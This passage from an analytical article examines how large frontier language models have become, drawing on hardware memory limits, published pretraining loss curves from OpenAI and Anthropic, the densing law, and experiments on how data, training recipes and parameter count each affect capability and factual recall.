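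No released model in the table with a disclosed size is larger than Grok 3, which is almost two years old. Models have likely grown beyond 3 trillion parameters, but the only evidence is estimates, a rival's claims and models that nobody outside xAI can use. If models had kept growing at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest would now have about 40 trillion parameters, so even a 10-trillion-parameter model would be well below that trend.

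### How Erdil's forecasts turned out

Erdil gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3 had more, and Llama 4 Behemoth had slightly more. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, with 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active, but did not release it.

The developers of GPT-5 and Claude 4, the models Erdil named as examples, have not disclosed their sizes. Thompson estimates that GPT-5 has 3 trillion parameters, which would make it larger than GPT-4. Nesov argued that a model of its quality did not need more than 900 billion, about half the size of GPT-4. The disclosed cases favor Erdil, but there are too few to show that he was right to say "most".

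He also forecast a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, a period that ends in 2028 and is about half over. If the starting point is Grok 3, the limit is 30 trillion parameters, and the forecast is on course because the largest model Musk has announced is a third of that size. If the starting point were instead a GPT-5 of 900 billion parameters, the release of a 10-trillion-parameter model would prove the forecast wrong.

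This forecast rested on a guess about what customers would pay. Erdil calculated that GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to roughly 100 trillion parameters, could run on 2024 hardware at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That approaches the cost of hiring a person for the same task. He expected models of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters to outcompete larger ones by reasoning for longer, though he called this speculation.

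### Omdia's figure of 5 percent a year

The market research firm Omdia describes the same years as a long standstill. In a report of spring 2026 it found that frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Neither Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* nor a report in the Cyprus Mail lists the models Omdia counted or says whether it used total or active parameters. Both choices matter a great deal, as these growth rates up to Kimi K3 show:

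| Starting model | Total parameters, change per year | Active parameters, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | +57% | −8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | +42% | −29% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | +14% | −26% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | about +240% | not known |

Kimi K3 appeared after Omdia's report, but ending the comparison with Grok 3 instead would make total parameters grow even faster. None of these comparisons gives annual growth close to 5 percent. At that rate, models would grow only 28 percent in five years. A model that much larger than Megatron-Turing NLG would have about 680 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as Grok 3.

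Omdia's number could come from a series that started with a much larger model. In January 2021 Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, an experimental mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Growth from that model to Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion, is about 5 percent a year. It is a guess that Omdia made this comparison. If it did, its result depends on treating a research prototype as the frontier model of 2021 and comparing it with a model that Meta never released.

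Omdia's explanation is also doubtful. Its analyst Alexander Harrowell links much of the slowdown to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Agents have less need for a larger model because part of their performance comes from that software, which runs on cheap, ordinary processors. This may help explain the model sizes that developers chose in 2025 and 2026, but it cannot explain a slowdown that began in 2021, before agents were in wide use.

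The finding does hold for active parameters, which have not grown among the models whose figures are public. Kimi K3 has 104 billion, fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. Developers have increased the number of parameters a model stores while using a smaller share of them for each token.

### How memory limits the size of models in use

Nesov thinks the main limit on model size in recent years was the memory of the machines that run models for users. Data centers group their chips, and chips exchange data much faster within a group than between groups. Until recently, a typical Nvidia group was a server of eight chips, with 0.64 terabytes of fast memory if the chips were H100s. The newer GB300 system joins 72 chips in one rack and has about 20 terabytes.

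About half of this memory can hold parameters, because users' key-value caches take up the rest. The 10 terabytes available for parameters in a GB300 rack can hold 20 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 10 trillion at 8 bits, which preserves quality better.

A larger model can be split across several groups, but every token then has to pass through the groups one after another. Nesov assumes that users want up to 80 tokens a second and that the model produces three tokens per pass by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. Each pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds.

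Reading the whole memory of a GB300 rack takes 36 milliseconds, so one rack is just fast enough. With two racks, each spends 18 milliseconds reading its parameters and 9 reading the caches of the users whose turn it is. A pass takes 54 milliseconds in total, which is too slow. The same calculation gives a limit for each generation of Nvidia hardware:

| System | Year in wide use | Memory per group | Groups in a row | Largest model at 4 bits |
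|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 terabytes | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 terabytes | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 terabytes | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 terabytes | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 terabytes | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 110 terabytes | 4 | 442 trillion |

The Rubin rack has no more memory than the GB300 rack, but that memory is almost three times as fast, so a token can pass through four racks in the time allowed. The Rubin Ultra rack has more than five times the capacity. Google's chips follow a different schedule, and the smallest groups of its Ironwood chips already have 50 terabytes of memory, so Nesov expected Google and its customer Anthropic to be able to serve very large models before OpenAI.

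Some models have exceeded these limits. GPT-4 was larger than the H100 limit in 2023, and Grok 3 was more than twice the H200 limit in early 2025. Models over the limit are slow and expensive to serve, which is consistent with GPT-4's price of $60 per million tokens. A company with few users, such as xAI at the time, can tolerate that more easily than OpenAI can.

The limit also applies much less to pretraining, where no user is waiting for the next token. 华尔街见闻 calculates that one copy of Kimi K3 at 16 bits per parameter takes up 5.56 terabytes, which would fit on about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times that memory, but developers can spread it over thousands of chips. The outlet thinks Moonshot probably trained K3 without large numbers of the new racks. Reinforcement learning is harder to spread out because the model has to write enormous amounts of text during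 training. Nesov believes this is why the largest models of early 2025 got less reinforcement learning than smaller ones.

The timing supports him. Developers began commonly planning models of several trillion parameters just as racks that could hold them arrived, and at 8 bits xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model would fill exactly half of a GB300 rack. His estimates for Claude are weaker support because he derives them partly from the hardware, so they would fit his theory even if it were wrong. He guesses that Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion total parameters and 1.3 trillion active.

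Nesov predicts that memory will stop being the main constraint with the next chips, Rubin Ultra. Their memory limit is 442 trillion parameters, but he expects the largest models of 2028 to have about 240 trillion, with 7.9 trillion active, because developers will lack the compute to train anything larger. Developers will also have less than a quarter of the fresh text that such a model would ideally need. Rubin Ultra racks may arrive late, though he thinks systems from Google, Amazon or AMD could take their place by the end of 2028.

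Nesov calculates that a developer could sell such a model's output for $70 per million tokens at a gross margin of 70 percent. Erdil calculated a price of $3,000 for a model less than half as large. Erdil's model would use about 14 trillion parameters for each token, so the number of active parameters explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from the hardware, since Erdil assumed 2024 chips and Nesov assumes chips that Nvidia has yet to deliver.

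A model with 240 trillion parameters would be 80 times the size of Grok 3. If one appeared before the middle of 2028, Erdil's forecast of less than tenfold growth would be wrong.

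## Pretraining losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Outsiders could not check this because the leading laboratories did not publish their losses. OpenAI published a record of its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. OpenAI's record includes Orion, whose loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's.

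### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. It called the model its largest yet, gave no parameter count and charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

The larger training run brought gains. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and GPT-4o scored 127, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

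By then, however, OpenAI had a cheaper way to get a bigger gain. In December 2024 it had released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. o1's base model (the network after pretraining, before any refinement) had the same loss as GPT-4o's, yet o1 scored 142.5. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had added about 15 points, compared with 10 from a much larger pretraining run. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July, because the new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a far lower price.

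The reports of late 2024 were right that the larger model was a commercial disappointment, but any suggestion that pretraining had stopped working was wrong. Bengio and colleagues judged that the improvement matched the scaling laws, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this precisely, because calculating the expected loss requires the model's size, data or compute.

### OpenAI's record from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

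Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, all measured on the same code from OpenAI's own software, which the models had not seen in training. He wanted laboratories to agree not to push loss below certain levels until they could adequately monitor the resulting models.

The table gives the values that two Chinese-language outlets took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

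| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | not known |

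Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5.

Pretraining loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model with a much lower loss. If Erdil's estimates are right, GPT-4o had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-4 and still had a slightly lower loss. OpenAI was making progress in pretraining during this period, but used it to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction.

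Even the small falls in loss since then greatly raise the probability a model gives to a long passage, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to about 47 percent. If both models use the same tokenizer, Astra gives a typical passage of 100 tokens about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o does.

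According to 自由時報, Pachocki also said that OpenAI's models gained important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8, and made breakthroughs on some open mathematical problems at around 0.76. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. These thresholds come from one company's models, which also received more reinforcement learning over the same period, so the lower loss may not fully explain the gains.

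### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses and estimated from the data where they met. Cotra and Denain report that the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that point and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model.

The factor of seven depends on the fitting method and the starting point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of about 4 to 10 under other ways of fitting the trend. Loss fell by 0.073 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.011 between GPT-4 and o3 in the following two years. A fit that began with GPT-4 would probably show an even flatter line before 2026 and so a larger factor.

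In all of these fits, the loss began to fall faster. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute reduces the loss by less each year, so either compute grew faster than before or methods improved faster.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the new pace lasts. From the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in two and a half to four months at the new pace of falling 0.156 a year, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the old pace of 0.022 a year.

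### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One possible explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. Pachocki thinks this could bring a rapid series of advances as early as 2027, but he credits progress in 2026 mainly to long-running research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. He is better placed to know than anyone outside the company, so his account counts against AI assistance as the main cause.

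gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, proposes a backlog instead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, it is also widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before that. The explanation then runs as follows:

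- OpenAI solved the problems that had been spoiling its large training runs.
- It applied two years' worth of ordinary improvements, made by human researchers, all at once.
- It had by then accumulated far more computing power than its last successful runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

The timing fits this explanation, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw calls it the null hypothesis, which any more dramatic explanation would have to improve on, but does not claim it is certain.

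If the backlog explanation is right, METR's slope for the flat years understates how fast research was advancing and its slope for 2026 overstates it, so neither is a good guide to the future. Loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about twice METR's earlier slope and a quarter of its later one. At that pace, loss would take about nine months to fall from 0.732 to 0.70.

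The shape of the curve could also come partly from OpenAI's change of tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the record may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many entries and cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it produces 5 percent fewer tokens from the test code, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would be equivalent to 0.961 under the new tokenizer, and GPT-4o's improvement on it would be 0.057 instead of 0.009. Part of the flat stretch would then be due to the tokenizer change, and METR's factor of seven would be too high. The 2024 change cannot explain the steep fall in 2026, however, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

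The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small test set makes each loss less certain, but it is less of a problem for comparisons, because all the models predict the same code and an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them similarly. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 0.1 spread over several successive models.

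Ord has also objected that the test consists only of code, which developers now focus on more than they used to. A newer model could have improved at code without improving much at predicting other text. Raschka expects some future gains to come from adjusting how much code goes into the training mix, the kind of change Ord has in mind.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so models that were better at code were generally better at prose too. But the correlation was sometimes weaker for individual datasets, so it may be weaker for OpenAI's test code, which all comes from one company's software.

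Changes in the training recipe are harder to rule out. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that some changes can raise a model's measured loss without making the finished model weaker, such as lowering the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining or adding other objectives to next-token prediction. If OpenAI had made the opposite kind of change in early 2026, loss would have dropped without a matching gain in ability.

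OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more data. Losses per character instead of per token, on several kinds of text, would remove the tokenizer problem and answer Ord's objection about code. The same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka requested, would show whether OpenAI's models had simply caught up with a trend that its failed runs had interrupted. The dates of the main technical improvements would show whether most of them came from 2024 and 2025, which would mean OpenAI was working through a backlog. Otherwise, outsiders will have to wait for the next few models. Loss should soon fall more slowly if OpenAI has used up a backlog, but keep falling fast if AI systems are speeding up the research.

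### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On December 4, 2026, he answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses, which 机器之心 reports together with AECI scores:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
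| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | between 3.5 and 3.7 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
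| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are far lower than OpenAI's, but each company used its own code. Readers can therefore compare only the slopes of the two curves, as oaoage explains.

Anthropic's loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. The last figure probably exaggerates the acceleration, because it compares a released model with an unreleased one, and companies often finish models months before they release them. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, both of which Anthropic has released, the total drop was only 0.013, about half the drop from Mythos Preview to the internal model.

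METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of this difference to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 2 percent a year and Anthropic's by about 6 percent. In 2026, OpenAI's fell by about 18 percent and Anthropic's by about 17 percent, counting its internal model. Since the 2026 rates were similar, OpenAI's acceleration looks larger mainly because its loss had been falling more slowly before.

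This is what we would expect if failed runs had delayed OpenAI and it then caught up. It also makes OpenAI's tokenizer or choice of test code a less likely cause, since Anthropic used its own. But OpenAI catching up cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. Something that affected both companies, such as more compute, better methods or help from AI systems, probably contributed.

### Loss and capability scores

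Kaplan objects to limits based on loss mainly because they don't account for what reinforcement learning adds. The three Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 even though o3's base model had the higher loss, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have near-identical pretraining losses, so OpenAI may well have built them on the same base model or very similar ones. A shared base model would explain the similarity, because products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss by definition. The comparison is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a given base model, but not that a better base model would add little.

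Ivanov used 19 open models to estimate roughly how much of their progress came with lower pretraining loss. The models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their progress (plausible range 35 to 75 percent) would have happened without any fall in loss. The rest accompanied better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and a fit to 19 models cannot prove that lower loss caused the higher scores.

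If pretraining accounts for roughly half of progress, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should be visible in capability scores. METR looked for an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index and in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Neither index had a break in its trend in early 2026.

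Score gains across OpenAI's models have not been proportional to reductions in loss. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141. At the same rate, the score would have risen by about 50 points, but it rose by 27, including whatever reinforcement learning contributed.

In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in their base model's loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. Both indices let models write as many tokens as are useful, so a model can improve its score in either way. On this account, OpenAI's gains from 2024 to 2025 came mostly from better use of output tokens, while its loss stayed flat. In 2026 more of the gain came from pretraining. The total could have kept rising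 at a steady rate if one source of progress slowed as the other sped up.

METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its full reports. The hypothesis requires a coincidence, because the two changes would have had to roughly cancel out. But it is easy to test by giving every model the same small limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should start to rise faster in early 2026.

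An earlier break in capability trends gives the idea some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures began to improve faster when reasoning models appeared, but an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning tasks, did not. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Whether a test shows an acceleration can evidently depend on how much freedom it gives models.

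The indices may also understate recent progress, since 10 points in 2026 could represent a larger improvement than 10 points in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their report that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Timing is another reason not to treat pretraining loss and capability scores as interchangeable. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, observes that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Some people credit this to coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it was simply the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had reached OpenAI a year earlier. On that reading, OpenAI's capability scores accelerated while its loss was flat,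 and kept to their earlier trend when its loss began to improve faster.

### What the losses show about model size

Neither lab gave the parameter counts or the amount of training compute behind the points on its curve. The falling losses are therefore strong evidence that pretraining still yields improvements, but they do not show that larger models are the reason.

The resources cannot be calculated from the losses either. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss on OpenAI's code falls with compute at an exponent of 0.165, which is within Pearce and Song's range. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.913 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then take about 16 times the compute if the lowest possible loss on that code were 0.5, but almost 2,000 times if it were 0.7. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the lowest possible loss, and much of the increase could have come from better methods rather than more chips.

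Anthropic's one clue comes from Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, who wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. Kaplan added that better algorithms had been the main source of recent gains in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

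These statements suggest that Anthropic's progress came more from better methods than from larger training runs, though the company also has a reason to emphasize this. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25.

A limit on compute does not determine how large the models are. Nesov guessed that Claude Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters. McCandlish did not say whether it is one of the models below the limit, but if it is, Anthropic could have trained it on at most about 13 trillion tokens, or 10 per active parameter. The same compute could have trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 167 trillion tokens.

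## What experiments show size adds beyond data and training method

Open models are better evidence of what size adds than the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published, because open models' sizes are public. Many small ones now beat older models many times their size, and some researchers conclude that size is losing its importance. But small models have gained most in mathematics and other reasoning, and little or nothing in recalling obscure facts.

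### Small models that beat larger ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker gives several examples of smaller models outperforming much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. She also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by benchmark score, and found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

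She returned to the argument in 2025 in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that need little training compute, such as distillation and step-by-step reasoning. According to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), she adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent". Lourie, Hu and Cho support this point in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a reanalysis of existing data which found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Size may still have helped in many of the other cases, since gains can be erratic or sudden.

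Hooker's pairs of models differ in much more than size. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, no amount of data would let an 8-billion-parameter model match a 180-billion-parameter one trained on more than about 440 billion tokens of the same text. Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. If the formula is roughly right, longer training alone cannot explain why Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, so Meta must also have had better data or methods. Better data or methods would presumably have improved a 180-billion-parameter model too. Llama-3.1-405B, from the same family as Llama-3 8B, was among the best open models of its time.

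The leaderboard plot also compares the single best small model with every large one, including the bad ones. The number of large models that the small model beats would therefore grow if people submitted more large models, even if the best of them kept their lead. To find out whether size is becoming less important, researchers have to compare the best models of each size over time.

### The densing law

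Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, put a speed on the progress of small models. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They measured it in three steps:

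1. They trained reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula for how the loss on benchmark answers falls with size and data.
2. The reference models were too weak to do much better than guessing, so they used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a benchmark score.
3. For each of 29 open base models, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

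The five benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 the following year. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, though later discussions of the law use 3.5 months. Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, attributes these gains to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing.

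Benjamin and Lawrence, two writers on LessWrong, ask whether the trend could reflect developers using ever more compute to train small models, since the law is based on parameter count and doesn't account for training compute. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density is therefore 2.9 (23 divided by 8) without any improvement in method. If it were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, its density would be 1.2.

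Longer training would therefore explain a rise of about 2.4 times, a small part of the more than thirtyfold rise that Xiao and colleagues measured. Better data and methods probably explain much of the rest. But some developers also train on material that resembles the tests, a problem the team says it has not solved. The team's choice of reference models also calls for caution, because Tsinghua and the company ModelBest develop the MiniCPM models that helped set the scale and that score well on it.

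The densing law, even if perfectly accurate, would not show that size has stopped helping. The method converts a model's score into a size, which works only if larger reference models score higher. The densest model is also not usually the most capable. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was one of the strongest open models but far from the densest.

Distillation also did not reliably raise density. Erdil thought it had helped developers shrink their models, but of the distilled or pruned models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its larger original. They suspect that developers did not train the others long enough after shrinking them.

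### How much came from data and how much from model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of training recipes and data on this progress. They took a public recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes, which cover architecture, optimizer and training settings, run from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The datasets begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they include UltraFineWeb, which was filtered with a classifier to keep web text likely to improve a model.

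Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since a statistical model that added an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

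If the gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 in six years. If developers could put the whole saving into smaller models and keep the number of training tokens the same, models of equal ability would halve in size every 13 months, about a quarter as fast as under the densing law. The comparison is loose, because the densing law covers a shorter and busier period and includes the effect of longer training. Still, it suggests that improvements in data and method do not generally halve model size every 3.3 months.

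The experiment does not measure the value of size, because it compares models at equal compute. It is also very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, while a run of 10^26 operations uses ten million times as much compute.

Patel and Han expect their result to change with scale. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can tolerate mediocre text, and heavy filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it dozens of times, so the factor of 12 could be lower for frontier models. The factor of 3.7 could be higher, because much research on model design aims to keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that small runs barely encounter.

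In one respect, however, the experiment understates the benefit of newer datasets, because it does not capture the advantage of their much larger size. A run of 5.8 billion tokens does not use up OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion. A frontier developer with only that much data would run out almost immediately.

Small experiments can still uncover methods that matter for large models. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a LessWrong post, the final runs in the papers that introduced mixture-of-experts and the transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) used around 10^19 operations. The researchers had probably found both ideas at a smaller scale. The post adds that these were unusually large advances. Discovering that a method helps is also easier than measuring how much it will help with ten million times the compute. So the result is good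 evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models, but weak evidence about their relative importance in frontier models.

### Factual recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested an ability that he expected better methods to leave unchanged. He assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of difficulty. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. Harder ones ask when National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940), or ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one of their papers. He used six models of increasing strength to set the levels. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

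He then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91 percent of the variation. Some of this correlation was inevitable because he had dropped the questions that a weaker model in his series answered and a stronger one missed. But size also explained 90 percent of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, a factual test he did not design, although only ten models had usable results.

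Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in recall, while active parameters explained 41 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap is partly an artifact, because most of these models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to show much of an effect. They still agree that total parameters predict recall better. A model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones recalls facts about as well as a dense model with 600 billion parameters.

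Li found no clear improvement over time in how well models of equal size recall obscure facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at equal size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which could be due to chance. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, as the densing law holds, recall would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence tested an earlier version of this result by controlling for developer and model family and by changing the scoring, and the result held each time. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because its creators did not intend it to cover the recall of obscure facts.

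"No clear improvement" does not rule out slow progress. Li's central estimate is equivalent to getting 27 percent more out of each parameter every year, and the top of his range to 84 percent more. The densing law would require an elevenfold gain a year.

### Why facts take up space

A skill is a procedure that covers many cases. A model that has learned to add can handle numbers it has never seen, and developers may find ways to teach it the procedure with fewer parameters. But a model can't use the other things it has learned to work out exactly when a particular university was founded. It may be able to narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, but that still leaves about 500 possibilities, or 9 bits. Experiments that Li cited found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each such date would take up about two to five parameters however good the training method.

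This limits the densing law. If the number of parameters needed to match Mistral-7B halved every 3.3 months after its release in September 2023, a model with about 2 million parameters would match it by December 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, that model could store only about a megabyte of information.

Models miss obscure facts partly because storage is limited and partly because most of those facts appear very rarely in the training text. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could in principle hold over 200 billion founding dates, far more than there are institutions, but the same parameters must also store everything else the model learns. In Li's data, models recalled more about places and institutions with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They were also more likely to give the correct name of a famous bridge than the year it opened, since most texts about a bridge leave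 out the year.

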